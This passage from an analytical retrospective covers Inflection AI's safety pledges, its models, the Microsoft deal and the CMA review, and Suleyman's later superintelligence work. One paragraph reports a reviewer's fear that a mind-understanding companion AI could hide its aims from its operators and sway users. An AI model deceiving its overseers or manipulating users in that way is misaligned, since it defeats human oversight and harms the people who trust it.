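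Inflection also made promises that outsiders could check. It planned to open its bug bounty programme to the public by the end of 2023 and to publish a technical paper on safety, which in July it had already described as "forthcoming". Wang and colleagues gave it credit for a bounty but not for reporting safety evaluations or advancing safety research, so the paper probably never came out.

Inflection's policy escaped some scrutiny because it came out too late for a review by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI. With help from Matthew Gray, Soares reviewed the policies of six other companies. He found none of them adequate and ranked Anthropic's best and Meta's worst. A ranking from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge covered the same six companies.

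Gray read Inflection's policy afterwards and approved of its statements on red-teaming and security, but the product worried him. Inflection wanted Pi to be a companion that helped people grow over years or decades, and was building a research team in psychology and sociology to that end. Gray feared that an AI specialised in understanding and changing minds would be better at hiding its aims from the people running it. Another commenter doubted that such a system would understand people any better than a model trained on a vast number of books. That is a good answer to the fear of deception, but it does not address the influence a trusted companion could have over its users, which Suleyman himself had listed among Pi's risks.

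At the summit, Inflection also joined an arrangement for government agencies to test new models before and after release, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

### The Seoul commitments

Inflection made its last major safety pledge in May 2024, two months after Microsoft hired most of its staff. It was one of 16 companies that signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each agreed to publish a framework for severe risks before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company had to set thresholds at which it considered a risk intolerable, describe how it would stay below them, and agree not to develop or deploy a model if it could not. These requirements addressed the main gap in Inflection's 2023 policy, which had no thresholds and restricted only launches.

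Inflection missed the deadline. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the published frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In late 2025, that list included documents from twelve developers, including all six companies that had signed the White House commitments alongside Inflection. It also listed Inflection among the Seoul signatories that had not yet published a framework.

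## How the forecasts fared and what Microsoft took over

Jurkovic expected Inflection to finish a model about as capable as GPT-4 by the end of 2023, and took seriously Suleyman's plan for models ten and then 100 times larger. Inflection launched its best model about ten weeks after that date, and it came close to GPT-4's capability. The company never announced a model that had used as much compute as GPT-4, and it lost almost all its staff to Microsoft twelve days after the launch.

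### Inflection-2 and Inflection-2.5

Inflection AI disclosed in *Inflection-2*, published on 22 November 2023, that it had trained its new model on 5,000 H100s, using about 10²⁵ FLOP. That was roughly 1,400 more chips than the cluster had in June. At 40 per cent utilisation, the run would have taken about two months, or less because Inflection did part of the arithmetic in 8-bit precision.

Inflection called Inflection-2 the second most capable language model in the world, conceding that it had not matched GPT-4. Inflection-2 scored 89.0 on HellaSwag, closing about a third of the gap between Inflection-1 and GPT-4, although the scores are not strictly comparable because OpenAI used a private set of questions. The model was also not ready for the public, since the company still had to fine-tune it before putting it into Pi. Jurkovic's forecast for 2023 therefore narrowly failed.

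The next model came closer. According to Inflection AI's *Inflection-2.5* (2024), published on 7 March, it reached more than 94 per cent of GPT-4's average performance with 40 per cent of the training compute. Inflection did not say how many chips it used. It gave a FLOP total for Inflection-2 but only percentages of GPT-4's compute for the other two models, so the remaining figures in this table are based on Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.

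| Model | Announced | Training FLOP | Share of GPT-4's compute | Inflection's own assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection-1 | June 2023 | about 8e23 | 4% | 72% of GPT-4's average performance |
| Inflection-2 | November 2023 | about 1e25 | about 48% | second only to GPT-4 |
| Inflection-2.5 | March 2024 | about 8e24 | 40% | over 94% of GPT-4's average performance |

The 94 per cent figure makes Inflection's model look closer to GPT-4 than it was. A model that answers 80 per cent of questions correctly when GPT-4 answers 85 per cent has 94 per cent of GPT-4's score but makes a third more mistakes. GPT-4 was also a year old by then, and for one of the programming tests Inflection compared its model with a GPT-4 result from May 2023. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison still thought the claim important if true. Willison (2024), in *Inflection-2.5*, put the model in GPT-4's class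 along with Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 and Mistral Large, and noted that there had been no contenders a month earlier.

On these figures, Inflection-2.5 used no more compute than Inflection-2, so a larger training run can't explain its better scores. The team evidently had technical skill as well as computing power. While testing the model, it found that nearly a quarter of the reasoning, mathematics and coding questions in MT-Bench, a popular benchmark, had wrong reference answers or flawed premises, and it published a corrected version.

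Inflection still planned larger training runs in November 2023, when it wrote that it looked forward to using "the full capacity of our 22,000 GPU cluster". It ended the announcement by inviting engineers to join as it scaled "100x from here". A run 100 times the size of Inflection-2's would have taken the full cluster more than three years.

If all 22,000 chips were running by December, as Suleyman had expected, Inflection could have completed two GPT-4-sized runs before it launched Inflection-2.5, but it announced no run of that size. The chips may have arrived late, and Inflection was using some H100s to serve Pi, which it said had one million daily users. The largest run the company disclosed was about a twentieth of the size of the smaller model Suleyman had promised, and about a two-hundredth of the size of the larger.

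### The deal of 19 March 2024

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a possible merger. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) is the most detailed public account of the deal, although the regulator blacked out most of the prices and staff numbers. It cites a letter of intent dated 1 March, six days before Inflection launched Inflection-2.5, so the company was already negotiating the departure of the people who had made the model when it presented the model as a milestone.

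Almost all of Inflection's team moved to Microsoft. Suleyman became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan became its chief scientist. Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property, so the team could keep using what it had developed and Inflection could still sell the same technology to others. Microsoft also paid Inflection and its shareholders to waive any legal claims over the hiring, and made no job offers until the waiver was in place. It enlarged an existing line of credit to Inflection and lent back some of the departing staff to help the company through the transition. Reuters reported in March 2024 that Microsoft was paying about $650 million.

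This was a licence-and-hire deal, in which a large company hires a start-up's team and licenses its technology without buying the start-up itself. Microsoft told the CMA that it had no use for a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark. It also argued that there was no merger to investigate, because the employees had each resigned and accepted a new job, as they were free to do.

The CMA rejected that argument. It reasoned that the people who develop an AI model are the core of the business because the technology quickly becomes outdated. It also reasoned that a team that moves together with its shared knowledge can amount to a business even if it brings nothing else. Microsoft had gained more than it could have by recruiting the same number of engineers one at a time. The regulator concluded that Microsoft had "substantively acquired" Inflection's ability to develop foundation models,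 the general models that products such as chatbots run on.

Along with the staff, Microsoft took over at least part of Inflection's computing power, which had been the strongest evidence for Jurkovic's claim. The CMA states that Microsoft "acquired compute clusters" and elsewhere says it acquired access to them, without disclosing the number of chips or the terms. Access is more likely, since Inflection almost certainly rented its hardware. The CMA did not need the transfer of computing power to reach its conclusion, but the transfer matters to anyone tracking who could train large models.

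### What the regulator found about Inflection's standing

The CMA decided that it could review the deal, then cleared it in September 2024 because Inflection had been too weak a competitor for its loss to matter. Pi ranked tenth of 14 chatbots by visits from the UK in February 2024, well behind the ninth. It had less than 5 per cent of the total, and its share was not growing.

Microsoft supplied the data behind these figures and chose the 14 chatbots, and the count omits app users. Visits also don't measure how long people stay, and Inflection AI reported that the average conversation with Pi lasted 33 minutes. But rival developers' accounts were consistent with the figures. Some called Inflection one of many competitors, while others did not know it well enough to comment. The CMA said their evidence pointed to "a peripheral competitor" without any material strengths, though two of them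 named its engineers and leaders as an advantage.

Internal documents from one company, whose name the CMA removed, contain a few references to Inflection as a potential competitor in AGI between late 2022 and mid-2023, usually alongside other start-ups, including Anthropic and Adept. Later documents tend to stress how Inflection differed from the company or to discuss its possible cloud arrangements. So the company had privately considered the idea in Jurkovic's title, but it seems to have lost interest at about the time he published the post.

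None of this settles whether Inflection could train frontier models, because the purpose of a merger inquiry is to judge whether customers will lose an option that matters to them. In the CMA's table for February 2024, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot were in the same band as Pi, below 5 per cent of visits. Character.ai, whose chatbots play fictional characters, had more visits than Claude, so using the table to rank frontier developers would have put Character.ai above Anthropic.

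The part of the decision about foundation models is more relevant to Jurkovic's question but does not answer it. In it, the CMA examined Inflection's early-stage plan to sell its models to businesses. One potential customer told the CMA it had considered testing Inflection's model but thought rivals were developing faster, and another saw nothing that made the model stand out. These are judgements about a product, and a company can train a very large model without having sold anything.

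Commercial weakness matters over a longer period because somebody has to pay for the next training run. Pi was free, and Microsoft told the CMA that too few people used it for subscriptions to be likely to fund Inflection's models. Microsoft had a motive to make Inflection look weak, since it wanted the deal cleared, but rivals without that motive also called Inflection peripheral. In the post, Jurkovic counted the money Inflection had raised but didn't consider where more would come from, a serious omission for a company whose costs rise about tenfold with each tenfold increase in model size.

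### What remained of Inflection

In April 2024 Jurkovic added a note to the top of *Inflection.ai is a major AGI lab*, writing that because of the company's "recent breakup" he no longer thought it was on track to be a major AGI lab. In the note, he withdrew only a prediction about Inflection's future, not the title's claim that it already was such a lab, and he did not mention where the staff had gone.

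Dropping the prediction was right. Sean White became Inflection's chief executive on the day of the deal and shifted the company to selling AI to businesses. In August 2024, Inflection limited how much free users could talk to Pi to "reduce the strain" on its chips, according to the CMA. A year earlier, it had been planning one of the largest clusters in the world. White told TechCrunch in November 2024 that the company had stopped competing to build next-generation models.

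That decision also makes Inflection's missing safety framework less serious. The company broke the promise it had made at Seoul, but by the time the framework was due, it was no longer trying to build frontier models, and the danger the promise addressed came mostly from other developers.

In June 2024 Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, the start-up that Jan Brauner had compared with Inflection in the comments on Jurkovic's post. Amazon hired Adept's chief executive, David Luan, and much of its team, and licensed its technology. Inflection and Adept had both lost their leaders to cloud providers within a year of the post's publication.

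### Suleyman's team at Microsoft

At Microsoft, Suleyman first ran Copilot and the company's other consumer AI products. He could not simply resume Inflection's plan for ever larger models, because Microsoft's contract with OpenAI limited how much computing power Microsoft could use to train its own model. In August 2025, while that limit was still in place, Microsoft AI released MAI-1-preview, a language model it said it had trained on about 15,000 H100s, three times as many as Inflection had used for Inflection-2. Microsoft and OpenAI removed the limit in late 2025, Fortune (2025) reported.

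Once the contract allowed it, Microsoft set up a "superintelligence" team under Suleyman to build what he called "humanist superintelligence". Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) reported that Simonyan and other senior researchers would shift their focus to the project. Two years earlier, Suleyman had rejected the AGI label for Inflection, saying it was not trying to build a superintelligence, so by his own definition the label now fitted his group at Microsoft.

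It had also become harder for outsiders to measure. In 2023 Suleyman had been open about how many chips Inflection had, but he declined to give Fortune a number for his new team.

In 2026 Microsoft reorganised its AI work, leaving Suleyman with the part most like a frontier lab. It divided Copilot into four areas and hired Ali Farhadi, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, to work under Suleyman. Windows Central's *Microsoft’s latest AI hire frees Mustafa Suleyman to chase superintelligence* said this freed him to work on in-house models. Suleyman had founded Inflection to make a consumer product, but he handed over Microsoft's consumer chatbot, Copilot, which Jacob Andreou was running by June, according to *The 33-year-old executive Satya Nadella is trusting to save Microsoft’s AI strategy* (Herrera, 2026).

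The models followed quickly. Microsoft presented seven at its Build conference in 2026, and eWeek's *Microsoft AI CEO* lists their uses as reasoning, coding, transcription, voice, and image generation and editing. Microsoft AI wrote in *Building a hill-climbing machine* that it trains its models from scratch and does not train them on the outputs of other labs' models (distillation). It was also designing its models to suit Microsoft's own chip, the Maia 200. Foley (2026) reported in *Microsoft 2.5* that by August Farhadi was leading the superintelligence team day to day and described its long-term mission as self-sufficiency.

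Suleyman was still chief executive of Microsoft AI in December 2026. At a Fortune conference, he said Microsoft was two or perhaps three months behind the "absolute frontier". He called this deliberate and gave the high cost of being at the front as the reason, though Lichtenberg (2026), in *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*, presents the remark as part of his case for putting safety first. In 2025 he had told Fortune that he wanted a team culture focused on "developing the absolute frontier". The gap may be a choice, or the group may still be catching up after a late start. Either way, Microsoft was closer to the frontier than Inflection ever came, since Inflection was comparing itself with a year-old model when it launched Inflection-2.5.

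Suleyman's public statements about danger have become much stronger. In 2023 he dismissed talk of existential risk as a distraction. In September 2026 he called for an "urgent public debate" and warned that AI could become a "catastrophic threat to human civilization", words that appear in the headline of TechRadar's *Microsoft's AI chief fires shots at Anthropic*. At the December conference he called safety, alignment and containment "the only thing that matters". Semafor's reporter on the superintelligence team thought his concern was genuine and noted that he had voiced it long before ChatGPT. The reporter added that it also suits Microsoft's business, since customers want reliable systems more than superintelligent ones.

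In February 2025, Microsoft published its Frontier Governance Framework, which covers advanced autonomy, cyberattacks, and help with weapons of mass destruction. Microsoft commits to pausing the development and deployment of a model if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. Inflection's policy had no such condition for stopping training. Microsoft decides for itself when a risk is sufficiently reduced, so the improvement over Inflection's policy depends on how Microsoft applies the rule.

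### Whether the deal made the warning moot

Jurkovic had warned that a fast-growing developer was taking too little care. The deal can be read as ending that problem. Inflection stopped training frontier models, which left one fewer company competing to build them. Its team joined Microsoft, which had more safety staff and a better record on the White House commitments, and which published a framework within a year. For about a year and a half, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI also kept that team from training the largest models. Someone who had worried in 2023 about Inflection's plan for a training run 100 times the size of GPT-4's could reasonably have stopped worrying about it.

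The warning can also be judged by what happened to Inflection's people and chips. The CMA found that Inflection's development work continued inside Microsoft, where the team had far more money and no longer needed Pi to succeed. Its leaders then moved from building a companion chatbot to explicitly pursuing superintelligence. Jurkovic stopped counting Inflection as an AGI lab in April 2024, but on this reading Microsoft AI should have been counted as one by November 2025.

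The second reading describes events since late 2025 better, but the deal's contribution is easy to exaggerate. Microsoft was developing large language models before Inflection existed, and it had its own reasons to depend less on OpenAI. It would probably have built a frontier team without Suleyman, perhaps more slowly. By 2026 its team also included researchers such as Farhadi who had never worked at Inflection. The deal's clearest effect was to put Suleyman in charge of Microsoft's effort. Jurkovic's readers had already found Suleyman's views on misalignment inadequate, and he now had the resources that Inflection had lacked.
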